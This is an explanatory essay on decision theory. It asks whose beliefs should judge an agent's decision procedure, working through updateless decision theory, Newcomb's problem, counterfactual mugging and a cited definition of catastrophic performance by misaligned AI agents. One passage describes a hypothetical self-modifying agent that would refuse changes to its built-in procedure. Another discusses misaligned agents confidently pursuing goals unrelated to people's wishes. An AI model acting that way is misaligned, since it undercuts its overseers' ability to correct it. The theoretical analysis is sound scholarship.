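# Whose beliefs, and held when, should be used to judge an agent's decision procedure

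## The question and the three standards of judgement

Designers often must decide how an agent will choose long before the choices arise. A hospital writes a treatment protocol in January for patients who will arrive in June. An engineer finishes a spacecraft's control software years before the craft reaches its planet, and a company trains an AI system for users nobody there has met. In each case the designer works with what she knows at build time, when she fixes the procedure, and the agent will later learn things she does not know.

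Judging whether a designer chose an agent's decision procedure well requires estimating the value of the agent's conduct, and that estimate depends on whose beliefs are used. They could be the designer's beliefs when she built the agent, the agent's beliefs once it has seen more, or the beliefs of an idealized reasoner who made none of the mistakes that either may have made. For most everyday procedures the choice of beliefs makes no difference, which is perhaps why designers seldom state it. It begins to matter when other parties forecast what the agent will do, or when the beliefs built into the agent are wrong.

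### Terms

A decision procedure is the rule or program an agent uses to turn its information into a choice. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe a doctor choosing a treatment. The harm depends only on the patient's disease and the treatment, but the doctor sees only symptoms, so her policy maps symptoms to treatments. Different procedures can produce the same policy. For example, a doctor who looks up treatments in a table and one who calculates probabilities may respond to any given symptoms with the same treatment.

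A prior is a probability distribution over possible situations, held before seeing a given body of evidence. An example is the belief, before any tests are done, that one in ten of a clinic's patients has a certain disease. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected payoff, calculated before the agent observes anything. For the policy "treat if the test is positive", this is the expected average result per patient, calculated before the clinic opens.

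An updating agent chooses each act using its beliefs after taking in what it has observed. After a positive test, for example, it raises its probability that the patient has the disease and picks the best treatment given that probability. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest ex ante value under a fixed prior, whatever it later observes. It treats the same patient because the best policy includes treating patients who test positive. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009, which the pseudonymous AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, summarises as choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility under the prior. The name is a little misleading, since an updateless agent does respond to what it observes, but it never uses those observations to re-rank its policies.

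A predictor is a party that forecasts the agent's policy and acts on the forecast, like a smuggler who studies a customs post's habits before choosing a road.

Two theories compete over how to rank acts. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both with one formula, in which the expected utility of an act a is a sum over possible worlds w:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

Here u(w) is the utility of the world and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for a credence (a degree of belief). Evidential decision theory fills the placeholder with the agent's credence in w conditional on doing a, and so ranks acts by how good she expects the world to be given that she does them. Causal decision theory fills it with her credence in w "imaged" on a, roughly the credence that w would result if she did a, and so ranks acts by what they would bring about. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and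 Soares 2017) retells the usual example, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Causal decision theory tells an agent who enjoys smoking to smoke, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. Evidential decision theory in its standard form tells her to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already chosen the contents of a box based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

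### Three standards

The build-time standard judges a procedure by its expected value under the designer's beliefs when she finalizes it. The later-information standard judges each act separately, by the payoff the agent can expect after making its observation. The idealized standard replaces the designer's and the agent's beliefs with those of a reasoner who starts with the right prior beliefs.

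Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys proposals, dating back to the 1950s, that a person's credences at any time should equal her "ur-prior" conditional on all the evidence she then has. On one reading, the ur-prior is an evidence-free prior, the credences she ought to have with no evidence. On others, it is the credences she in fact began with, or her standards for weighing evidence. One motive for the rule is that it repairs mistakes. Suppose a designer misread a report last year and has updated correctly ever since. Ordinary updating carries the error forward because each new belief starts from the previous one. Conditionalizing the ur-prior on all her evidence removes the error. But it is hard to know which ur-prior to use. *Impermissive Bayesianism* calls the thesis that any body of evidence fixes a single rational state of belief Evidential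 Uniqueness. Without that thesis, there may be several idealized reasoners, and they may grade the same procedure differently.

A designer can want an agent to act on later information without using that information to judge its decision procedure. Part of the later-information standard's appeal comes from confusing the two. A protocol that ignored a test result would waste the test, but the ex ante value of "treat if the test is positive" already takes every possible result into account, weighted by its probability. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an agent that selects whole policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, while an agent that conditions on them cannot always reproduce the best policy. Wanting a responsive agent is therefore no reason to adopt the later-information standard. That standard also differs from hindsight, which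 uses information that neither the designer nor the agent had at the time of the decision, such as the later death of a patient whom the agent sent home after a negative test.

### When the standards agree

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, x for an observation and u(s, a) for the payoff of act a in state s. The prior is P(s, x), and the policy π assigns an act π(x) to each observation. Its ex ante value is

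V(π) = Σₓ Σₛ P(s, x) · u(s, π(x)) = Σₓ P(x) · [ Σₛ P(s | x) · u(s, π(x)) ]

The square bracket is the expected payoff of π(x) for an agent that has updated on x. If P(s, x) does not depend on the agent's policy, and the payoff after x does not depend on what the agent would have done after some other observation, then changing the policy at one observation changes only the bracket for that observation. An agent that picks the best act after each observation therefore maximizes every bracket, and because no weight P(x) is negative, it also maximizes the sum. Conversely, a policy that maximizes the sum must pick the best act after every observation with positive probability, since replacing a worse act there with a better one would raise the sum.

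The idealized standard also agrees with the other two if the designer's beliefs P are the ideal prior Q conditional on her evidence e. Then P(s | x) equals Q(s | e, x), so each act's expected utility given x is the same whether it is calculated with P or with Q and e, and the same act is best.

A medical test illustrates the sum. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the test comes back positive for 90 of them and for 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Leaving a sick patient untreated does 100 units of harm, treating a sick patient leaves 20, treating a healthy patient does 10, and leaving a healthy patient untreated does none. If payoff is measured as harm avoided, the best policy is the one with the smallest total harm.

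| Policy | Harm after a positive test | Harm after a negative test | Total per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat after a positive test only | 3,600 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Treat nobody | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Treat everybody | 3,600 | 7,400 | 11,000 |
| Treat after a negative test only | 9,000 | 7,400 | 16,400 |

A doctor who updates on test results treats a patient whenever the probability of disease exceeds one in nine, the point above which treatment is worthwhile. A third of the patients who test positive are sick, compared with only about 1.4% of those who test negative, so she treats the first group and sends the second home. She arrives at the policy with the lowest total without looking at the last column.

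The result extends to agents that act several times. AlephNeil observes that if a player forgets nothing and the game contains only her own moves and chance events, she can work backwards from the end and solve each decision with updated beliefs.

### Where the agreement breaks

A predictor breaks the assumption that P(s, x) stays fixed. Suppose a gang locks a firm's data, which are worth 50, and demands a ransom of 10. Once the gang has attacked, paying costs 10 and refusing costs 50, so an updating firm pays. Now suppose the gang studies its targets and attacks only firms it expects to pay. A policy of paying then costs 10, while a policy of refusing costs nothing because the gang doesn't attack. Even if the gang attacks refusers by mistake with probability q, refusing costs 50q on average and remains the better policy as long as q is below one in five. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*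 similarly concludes that the best policy against a blackmailer with a computer virus is to refuse, even after seeing that the virus is loose.

Ex ante value itself becomes harder to define here. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that a causal decision theorist's choice of policy depends on which earlier moment counts as "ex ante" and on how the predictor makes the forecast. They adopt an evidential reading to avoid this complication. A designer who reasons causally cannot avoid it, because she may build the agent before or after the forecast.

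The agreement also fails when designer and agent hold different priors, even without a predictor. Suppose the designer of the clinic's software believes that one patient in ten is sick, but the software starts from one in a hundred. After a positive test, it puts the probability of disease at about 4%, well under the one-in-nine threshold, and sends the patient home. The software updates correctly but treats nobody, which by the designer's beliefs results in 10,000 units of harm per 1,000 patients when 4,600 was possible. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with the philosopher David Christensen that there is no general rational pressure on one agent to match its credences to another's, though groups whose members disagree can be worse off for it. So the software may be rational even though it serves this designer poorly.

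The prior may also change in a way that updating does not cover. Updating shifts probability among possibilities already under consideration, so it cannot give any to one that nobody had thought of, such as a new disease that triggers the same test. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents that come to conceive of such a possibility, which they call awareness growth. The agents they favour then replace the old prior with the one they now think they should have had at the outset. Every policy then has two ex ante values, one under each prior.

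Two less common failures belong here too. AlephNeil's backward calculation assumes a player with a good memory, and it can go wrong if she returns to a situation without knowing that she has been there before. The other failure affects agents that have a set of priors and choose the option with the best worst case. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a fair coin that is tossed twice, where the second toss may depend in any way on the first. Suppose the agent can bet on heads at the second toss, winning 2 or losing 1. Before the first toss, "always bet" has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution in the set, because the second toss is fair overall. Once the agent has seen the first toss, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is then a certain loss, so the agent declines the bet whether the first toss was heads or tails. Grünwald and Halpern say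 that this reversal cannot happen with a single distribution.

### The prior as yardstick and as component

The clinic's software had one prior, and the designer judged the software by another. An evaluating prior is the one somebody uses to score a procedure from outside. An installed prior is the one the agent itself reasons from, and it is part of what the designer builds. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives an example of an installed prior. A designer who never wants an agent to take a certain action can give it a starting belief worth β imaginary past cases in which people did not reward that action. The larger β is, the less experience changes the agent's belief, and at β = ∞ the prior becomes a prohibition. For example, an agent that starts with one imaginary case in favour and 99 against puts the chance of reward at 1%, and 100 real cases in favour raise that to about 50%. With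 9,999 imaginary cases against, the same experience raises it to only 1%.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, had to decide which of the two priors their theory should use. They want to distinguish AI agents that merely fall short of the best from agents that do catastrophic damage, and for that they define two reference points. Baseline value, V∅, is the expected payoff if the designer deploys no agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected payoff of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want; formally, it is a random trajectory independent of the true reward function and with the simplest possible distribution. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

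V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

In the toy example, a state moves around a 48-by-48 grid with one best square and one worst square, both in unknown places. Past human effort has already brought the state near the best square. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with a performance of 3.9 or less has undone at least half of the benefit.

Every quantity in that inequality is an expectation, so each depends on someone's beliefs. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's. She may not know how the world works, which they call empirical uncertainty, or she may lack the time to write down exactly what she knows or wants, which they call specification uncertainty. Their measure averages over the different agents she might end up building, and they describe it as an expectation formed before she deliberates about the design. It is therefore a build-time standard,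 though it uses her beliefs from slightly before she builds the agent.

Their Appendix B gives two reasons. First, earlier work often reads the prior as the agent's initial beliefs, a distribution that the designer gives it. They argue that the prior is then "simply an algorithmic component chosen by the designer" and so is part of what is being evaluated. Second, they are studying catastrophes caused by misaligned agents, and for that purpose the relevant beliefs are those of the designer or some third party.

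The clinic example supports the point about components. Under the software's own prior of one in a hundred, treating nobody has an expected harm of 1,000 units per 1,000 patients, compared with 2,260 for the protocol the designer wanted. The software scores better because an agent that maximizes expected payoff under its own prior always gets the highest possible score from that prior. If its prior ruled out illness entirely, its expected harm under that prior would be zero. Judging such agents by their own priors cannot help anyone choose among them, because they all pass.

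The grid example supports the point about purpose. In it, an agent is certain, without evidence, that a particular square is the best one, and it goes there and stays. Under its own beliefs it expects about 0.96 units of reward per step, but under the designer's beliefs the square is unrelated to her wishes, so the expected reward is 0, exactly the orthogonal level. Scoring this agent by its installed prior would make it look close to perfect, even though it is the agent that best fits the paper's notion of catastrophe.

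Statisticians made a similar separation earlier. *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination* (2021) credits O'Hagan and Stevens (2001) with the case for using separate beliefs at the design and analysis stages of a clinical trial. In *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023), the "design prior" represents what the researcher expects or would find worth detecting, and the "analysis prior" is used for inference once the data are in. Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, shows how the usual shortcut of using one prior for both can make an experiment look more informative than it is. The standard measure of how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty can never be negative if one averages over the model's own predictions. If the prior is wrong, that average is taken over a "fictitious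 data distribution" and is a poor guide to what the experiment would teach.

Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, gives a reason to think that a good designer should sometimes choose an agent whose beliefs differ from her own, so the distinction between the two priors matters. He studies an organization that picks an employee by how strongly the employee reads the evidence, and he proves that the well-calibrated employee is best only if the expected conflict of interest is the same after every signal. Suppose half of a firm's staff deserve a bonus of 1 and half deserve 0, and a manager sees a report that is right 80% of the time. The firm wants him to pay 0.8 after a good report and 0.2 after a bad one, which minimizes its average squared error. The manager is soft-hearted and would like to give 0.4 to people who deserve nothing. If he reads the reports correctly, he pays 0.88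 and 0.52, and the firm's average squared error is about 0.214. If he wrongly thinks the reports are infallible, he pays 1 and 0.4, and the error falls to 0.200, so the firm does better when he holds the false belief. The firm has to use its own beliefs to measure this improvement correctly, because under the manager's false belief the error would be calculated as 0.08.

Appendix B does not settle what to do when the designer herself is wrong. In a reversed version of the clinic example, she believes that one patient in a hundred is sick, when the true figure is one in ten. Under her prior, software that starts from the correct figure, and so treats patients who test positive, does 2,260 units of harm, while software that treats nobody does 1,000. She therefore prefers the worse software, and her patients suffer 10,000 units of harm when they might have suffered 4,600. The appendix mentions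 "some third party", which leaves room for a better-informed judge, but it does not explain how to find one. Without such a judge, the designer can include her uncertainty in the prior she uses to compare the software. If she gives equal weight to one in a hundred and one in ten, the expected harm is 3,430 units for treating positive tests and 5,500 for treating nobody, so she chooses the better software without knowing which figure is true.

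## Newcomb's problem with a prediction made before or after the agent is built

The designer of the clinic's software could change which patients received treatment, but not how many were sick. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a designer's choice of procedure may also change the situation the agent meets. A designer who reasons causally will think it can do so only if she builds the agent before the prediction is made.

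The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in box B only if she forecast one-boxing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, her forecasts have been right 99% of the time. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what box B holds. An evidential agent takes only box B because one-boxing is good evidence that the million is there.

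### Two build dates

Suppose first that the predictor reads the finished agent's code before filling the boxes. For a causal designer, installing a one-boxer gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A two-boxer always collects the $1,000 but gets the million only when the predictor errs, so it is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The designer therefore installs one-boxing, even though she would take both boxes if she faced them herself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would likewise readily bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction. The same agent would refuse to bind itself against smoking in the smoking lesion case.

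Now suppose the predictor filled the boxes before the designer began work. Let p be the designer's probability that box B is full. The decision procedure she installs cannot change p.

| Installed procedure | Prediction after the build | Prediction before the build |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Two-boxing is now $1,000 better whatever the predictor forecast. The designer may well suspect that the predictor foresaw that a causal designer would build a two-boxer. In that case p is about 1%, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing has one of $11,000. She still installs two-boxing, and her agent will probably leave with $1,000.

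A causal designer's ranking of one-boxing and two-boxing can reverse without any news about the boxes. If the predictor makes the prediction on a Tuesday, the designer prefers an agent that one-boxes on Monday and one that two-boxes on Wednesday, though all she has learned in between is that Tuesday has passed. For a causal designer, the build-time standard therefore needs both her beliefs about the world and an account of which parts of it her choice can still affect.

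Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the decision theory an agent follows as a variable in a causal diagram and scores a theory by how a population would fare if some intervention, such as education, imposed that theory on everyone. In such a diagram, the two versions of Newcomb's problem differ by one arrow, from the decision theory to the prediction. The arrow is present if the predictor examines agents after the intervention and absent if she finished examining them before it.

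The relevant date is when the predictor gathered her information, which may be long before she makes the forecast. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. From any standpoint after the birth, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing. Similarly, a predictor might study a designer's lecture notes in spring and fill the boxes in autumn on that basis alone. A designer who builds her agent in summer cannot influence the forecast, even though the predictor has not made it yet. A "prediction before the build" is best understood as one that rests wholly on information from before the build. This distinction can still be unclear, since a company that trains an AI model over several months has no single build date.

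### When the designer does not know the date

Often a designer will not know who has studied what, or when. Let q be the probability she gives to a prediction made after the build, and suppose the agent cannot tell which kind it faces, so that she must install one answer for both. One-boxing gains $979,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second. Its expected advantage in dollars is

q × 979,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000 = 980,000q − 1,000

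One-boxing is ahead once q exceeds 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. At q = 0.5, it is ahead by $489,000. At q = 1 in 1,000, just below the threshold, two-boxing is ahead by $20.

The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If box A held $100,000, q would have to exceed about 10%. The threshold also rises if the predictor is less accurate. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues put the value of one-boxing at $750,000 and of two-boxing at $251,000. The threshold is then 1 in 500, and at 51% accuracy it is 1 in 20.

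A causal designer who is wrongly sure that the prediction was made before her agent was built will install two-boxing and give up $979,000 in expectation. If she instead wrongly believes that the predictor will read her agent, she will install one-boxing and give up only $1,000. So if she has any real doubt about the date, her own principles imply that she should install one-boxing.

An agent already facing the boxes can reach one-boxing by a similar calculation if it suspects that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make her forecast. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with a perfect predictor and a 50% credence in being the simulation, a causal agent should value one-boxing $499,500 more than two-boxing. In their case the agent is unsure whether it is the simulation, whereas q reflects the designer's uncertainty, which the agent need not share.

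### The successor that causal decision theory recommends

If the agent can tell whether the prediction was made before or after it was built, a designer who follows causal decision theory can do better than making it always one-box or always two-box. She builds it to one-box if the predictor examined the finished agent and to two-box otherwise. By her calculation, it will win (1 − q) × $1,000 more on average than an agent that always one-boxes, where q is the probability that the predictor examined the finished agent.

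In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein arrive at a dated procedure of this sort by asking how a causal agent would rewrite itself if it could. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play each other at time 4. At time 1, causal reasoning favours rewriting itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If the agent misses that chance, then at time 3 each copy takes the other's choice as fixed, so neither rewrites itself, and both defect and get 1.

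The agent has the same preferences and method at both times, but it traces consequences from a different point. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent's target changes over time, because at each moment the agent counts only what it can affect from then on. At any time t, the agent would like to stop this change, so causal decision theory recommends that it rewrite itself into a successor that always does what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t.

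To construct such a counterfactual, one takes a causal model of the world at time t, changes what the agent is set to do, and traces the effects forward. If a predictor examines the agent an hour after t, the change affects her prediction, so the successor counts that prediction among the consequences of its policy and one-boxes. If she finished her examination an hour before t, the change can't affect her prediction, so the successor two-boxes. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the successor would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t but keep doing badly in those that began earlier.

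A causal designer is in the same position as the agent at t, except that she builds a new agent and it would rewrite itself. The decision procedure she installs includes her build date, and the new agent has no reason to remove that date later. If someone offered ten years later to move the date forward to the present, the agent would refuse, because it would then two-box against everyone who examined it during those ten years and, judged from the original date, forfeit $979,000 each time. Moving the date back would give up $1,000 against each earlier predictor and, judged from the original date, gain nothing, so the agent would refuse that change too.

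Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a web article that Eliezer Yudkowsky edited, describes a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. A predictor scans the agent at either 6am or 8am and makes her prediction at 9am. In both cases she foresees the rewrite and expects exactly the program that will face her. Yet the agent two-boxes if the scan was at 6am and one-boxes if it was at 8am. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent wins $11,000 on average in the first case and $990,000 in the second. Critics of causal decision theory call the rewritten agent "Son-of-CDT".

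### Whether the date is arbitrary

Arbital treats this dependence on 7am as a sign that something is wrong with causal decision theory. The article favours "logical" decision theories, under which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm everywhere the algorithm is run or predicted. Such an agent would want its successor to choose as it does, so the same principle covers both acting and designing successors, whereas a causal theorist needs a separate principle for successors that refers to a particular time. The article compares this to a theory of evidence that applies the same rules to everything except the statements of Fred from accounting, which everyone must simply believe. It adds that, before the predictor arrives, a causal agent might pay $100 for an assistant who threatens to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind, and afterwards pay another $100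 to send the assistant away.

The causal theorist can reply that a designer affects only what comes after her. At 7am she can still affect a scan at 8am but not one from 6am, so she would be foolish to treat them alike. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory whom Arbital quotes, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who admits that she would be richer if she were the one-boxing type, like her friend Irene. Rachel says that she wishes she had Irene's options but does not endorse Irene's choice. A designer who comes after the prediction can take the same attitude. She may hope to find that her agent one-boxes, since that would be good news about what is in the box, and still build one that takes both boxes.

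A causal decision theorist can accept that a designer would sometimes build an agent to one-box and still deny that one-boxing is rational. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, rejects causal decision theory but offers its defenders an analogy. If a predictor paid millions to people who believed that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes that causal theorists evaluate acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also separates what an engineer should build from what it is rational to do, and adds that what the engineer should build depends on the environment. For example, a wise engineer will not build a kind of agent that somebody is set to punish.

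This reply explains why the designer treats the two scans differently. It explains less well why the agent does, since at 9am the agent can affect neither scan. A causal theorist can accept this, because a tool need not share its maker's reasons, but then the agent she installs is no longer a causal decision theorist. A formal theory can also leave open whether a new procedure affects only the future. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski leaves that premise out of the general formalism for agents that modify themselves and lets the description of each decision problem supply it.

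The date also creates a practical problem, because other people can exploit it. In a variant of their virus case, Soares and Fallenstein give a blackmailing researcher a copy of the agent's original source code. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after she obtains the code and before she decides. A causal agent does not rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher is reasoning about the old code, which the rewrite cannot change. If the agent is certain that she will release the virus anyway, refusing only raises its loss from $100 million to $150 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse.

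A human designer who writes the code before the researcher gets it can avoid the trap by purely causal reasoning, because her choice influences the researcher. She can program the agent to refuse. If she leaves this to the agent, the agent will not make the repair, because it will be reasoning from a later date than she was.

### Evidential designers and predictions before birth

For an evidential designer, installing a one-boxer is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw a one-boxer and filled the box, provided that the predictor's 99% accuracy extends to forecasts made before the build. Whether she builds on Monday or Wednesday, a one-boxer scores $990,000 and a two-boxer scores $11,000, so she installs a one-boxer. Her calculation does not use q.

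An evidential designer's answer depends on what she knows. If she has looked inside box B, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, and two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever she saw. The same holds if she knows exactly what the predictor relied on and how the predictor used it. MacAskill makes a similar point about a world of long-dead predictors. He would hope that his child followed evidential decision theory if he did not know what was in the boxes, and causal decision theory if he knew and she did not. Soares and Fallenstein remark that evidential decision theory is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons. An evidential designer, too, can therefore permanently shape her agent according to what she knew when she built it.

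Meacham uses a prediction made before the agent's birth to test a defence of standard decision theory. According to this defence, a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan. But in this case, a causal agent who can bind itself to anything takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, because even its earliest commitment comes after the prediction. A designer working before the prediction could have made the agent a one-boxer for causal reasons, so the agent's ability to bind itself does not make up for having been designed after the prediction.

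Meacham then changes the case so that the agent's initial credences already reflect what is in the boxes. An evidential agent now also takes both boxes and ends up poor, even if it can bind itself. He denies that this counts against evidential decision theory, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich. He gives a similar reply to judging the agent by the true chances instead: the agent either does not know those chances or has beliefs that conflict with them, and its poverty is unsurprising in both cases.

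That defends the agent's reasoning relative to the prior installed in it. But suppose an evidential designer lets a data feed set the agent's starting beliefs and does not read them. She expects this agent to earn $11,000, and she would expect one that took only box B regardless of its starting beliefs to earn $990,000. She has reason to build the second agent, even if the first makes no mistake given its own beliefs.

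## Counterfactual mugging: a bet on a coin that has already landed

A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem usually leaves with a million dollars, but in counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows the policy with the highest ex ante value can end up with only a loss, and it knows this when it acts. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case under that name. A predictor known to be honest tells the agent that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, then asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she had predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent will never meet her again, so paying cannot earn it a reputation.

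Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Nesov rules out such a contract by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

A commenter on the post gave an everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. You are out, so your neighbour spends $100 on one of them for you, and it loses. Some commenters thought you would owe him the $100. Others pointed out that you will go on living next to him, and nothing in the story makes your share of a winning ticket depend on whether you would pay for a losing one.

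### Dai's updateless theory

Five months later, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an algorithm that pays. Dai imagines an AI with access to its own source code S and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data. He treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, so S's output for X determines what happens wherever the program calls S with that input, including inside a predictor's simulation. The algorithm works as follows.

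1. The programmer gives S a list of programs that the universe might correspond to, and a utility function over the ways they could run. In the simplest case this amounts to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run.
2. S receives the input X.
3. For each possible output Y, S supposes that it returns Y and estimates how likely each combination of histories E would then be. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and leaves its workings as an open problem.
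4. S calculates the expected utility of each output, EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) · U(E).
5. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

S never lowers the probability of a program because of the information in X. It may ignore a program that never calls it with X, but only if S's output makes no difference in that program.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program. In Nesov's labelling, the agent starts with $100. After tails, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay. After heads, it calls the predictor, who works out what S would have done after tails, and it adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay". With a perfect predictor, a payer ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. A refuser ends with $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950. The input "tails" does not change this sum, because, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains,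 the agent's decision affects both worlds and both keep equal weight. ("UDT" is short for updateless decision theory.)

The predictor need not be perfect. Dai requires only that paying make the reward sufficiently more likely. With a fair coin and Nesov's amounts, the required increase is one percentage point, because an extra one-point chance of $10,000 is worth $100.

Dai's agent can still learn. In another of his examples, an urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability of red before each draw. Its answers are scored by a logarithmic rule. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the balls left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An updating agent would give the same answers. The two agents act differently in the mugging because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

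Dai revised the algorithm in 2010 because the first version, which picks each output separately, can fail to coordinate its choices. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, describes an agent that sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently after the other result. If the agent gives probability r to its other self choosing $10, then $10 is worth 10r and $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so the first version takes $10 whenever r exceeds two thirds. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) explains that the revised version scores every mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, then looks up its actual input in the best mapping. It therefore takes $20 after either result. In the mugging only one input calls for a choice, so both versions pay.

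### What a paying agent is worth at each moment

Now suppose a designer builds the agent and, if the coin lands heads, the predictor examines the finished agent before deciding whether to reward it. The table gives the value of a procedure that pays, compared with one that refuses.

| Moment of evaluation | Beliefs about the coin | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Heads and tails equally likely | $4,950 |
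| After the toss, designer ignorant of the result | Heads and tails equally likely | $4,950 |
| After the toss, designer knows it was tails | Certainly tails | −$100 |
| After the predictor has told the agent | Certainly tails | −$100 |

The coin lands between the first row and the second, but the value doesn't drop until the designer hears the result. Nesov makes the same point about chance in a postscript to his post, where he asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse. On that assumption, the result was settled long before the toss, and the 50% reflected only somebody's ignorance. If a settled result were a reason to refuse to pay, it would have been a reason before the toss as well.

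Let h be the designer's probability that the coin landed heads. Paying is worth

h × 10,000 − (1 − h) × 100 = 10,100h − 100

which is positive when h exceeds 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. So a rumour of tails is rarely enough to change her mind. If her informant is right 95% of the time, h is 5% and a paying agent is still worth $405. At 99% reliability it is worth $1, and at 99.5% it loses $49.50 on average. Two designers working on the same afternoon, one of whom has seen the coin, should install different policies. One who builds her agent a year after the toss, having heard nothing, should install the same policy as one who builds before it.

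A causal designer still cares when the predictor examines the agent, as in Newcomb's problem. According to the wiki article, a causal agent will refuse to commit once the predictor has copied it, even if it hasn't yet heard how the coin landed. It no longer counts the reward, so it values a commitment to pay at 0.5 × −$100 = −$50. An evidential agent will commit any time before it hears the result, provided it regards its choice as evidence about the prediction.

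Demski considers a version in which the agent gets partial information about the coin. The stakes are $10 and $100, and the coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. The predictor first shows the agent some demonstration tosses. Suppose she decides on the reward by asking what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses. The best policy is then to pay unless the probability of tails exceeds 10/11. After eight tails in a row, the probability of another is 9/10, so the agent pays. After ten in a row, it is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

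Suppose instead that the predictor averages over every sequence of demonstration tosses the agent might have seen, and gives the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Paying after ten tails now also raises the chance of a reward in worlds where the tosses went differently, so the best policy is to pay regardless of how the tosses landed. Demski concludes that an updateless agent should act on information exactly when the predictor's counterfactual reasoning takes that information into account.

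### Installing a policy that is sure to lose

Suppose the designer hears "tails" before she builds. Should she still install an agent that pays?

The case against paying is that the agent will lose $100 and nobody she can still affect will gain anything. In Newcomb's problem, people defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. Schwarz describes the intuition driving Yudkowsky and Soares as the idea that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent. But among agents who have heard "tails", those who refuse to pay are richer.

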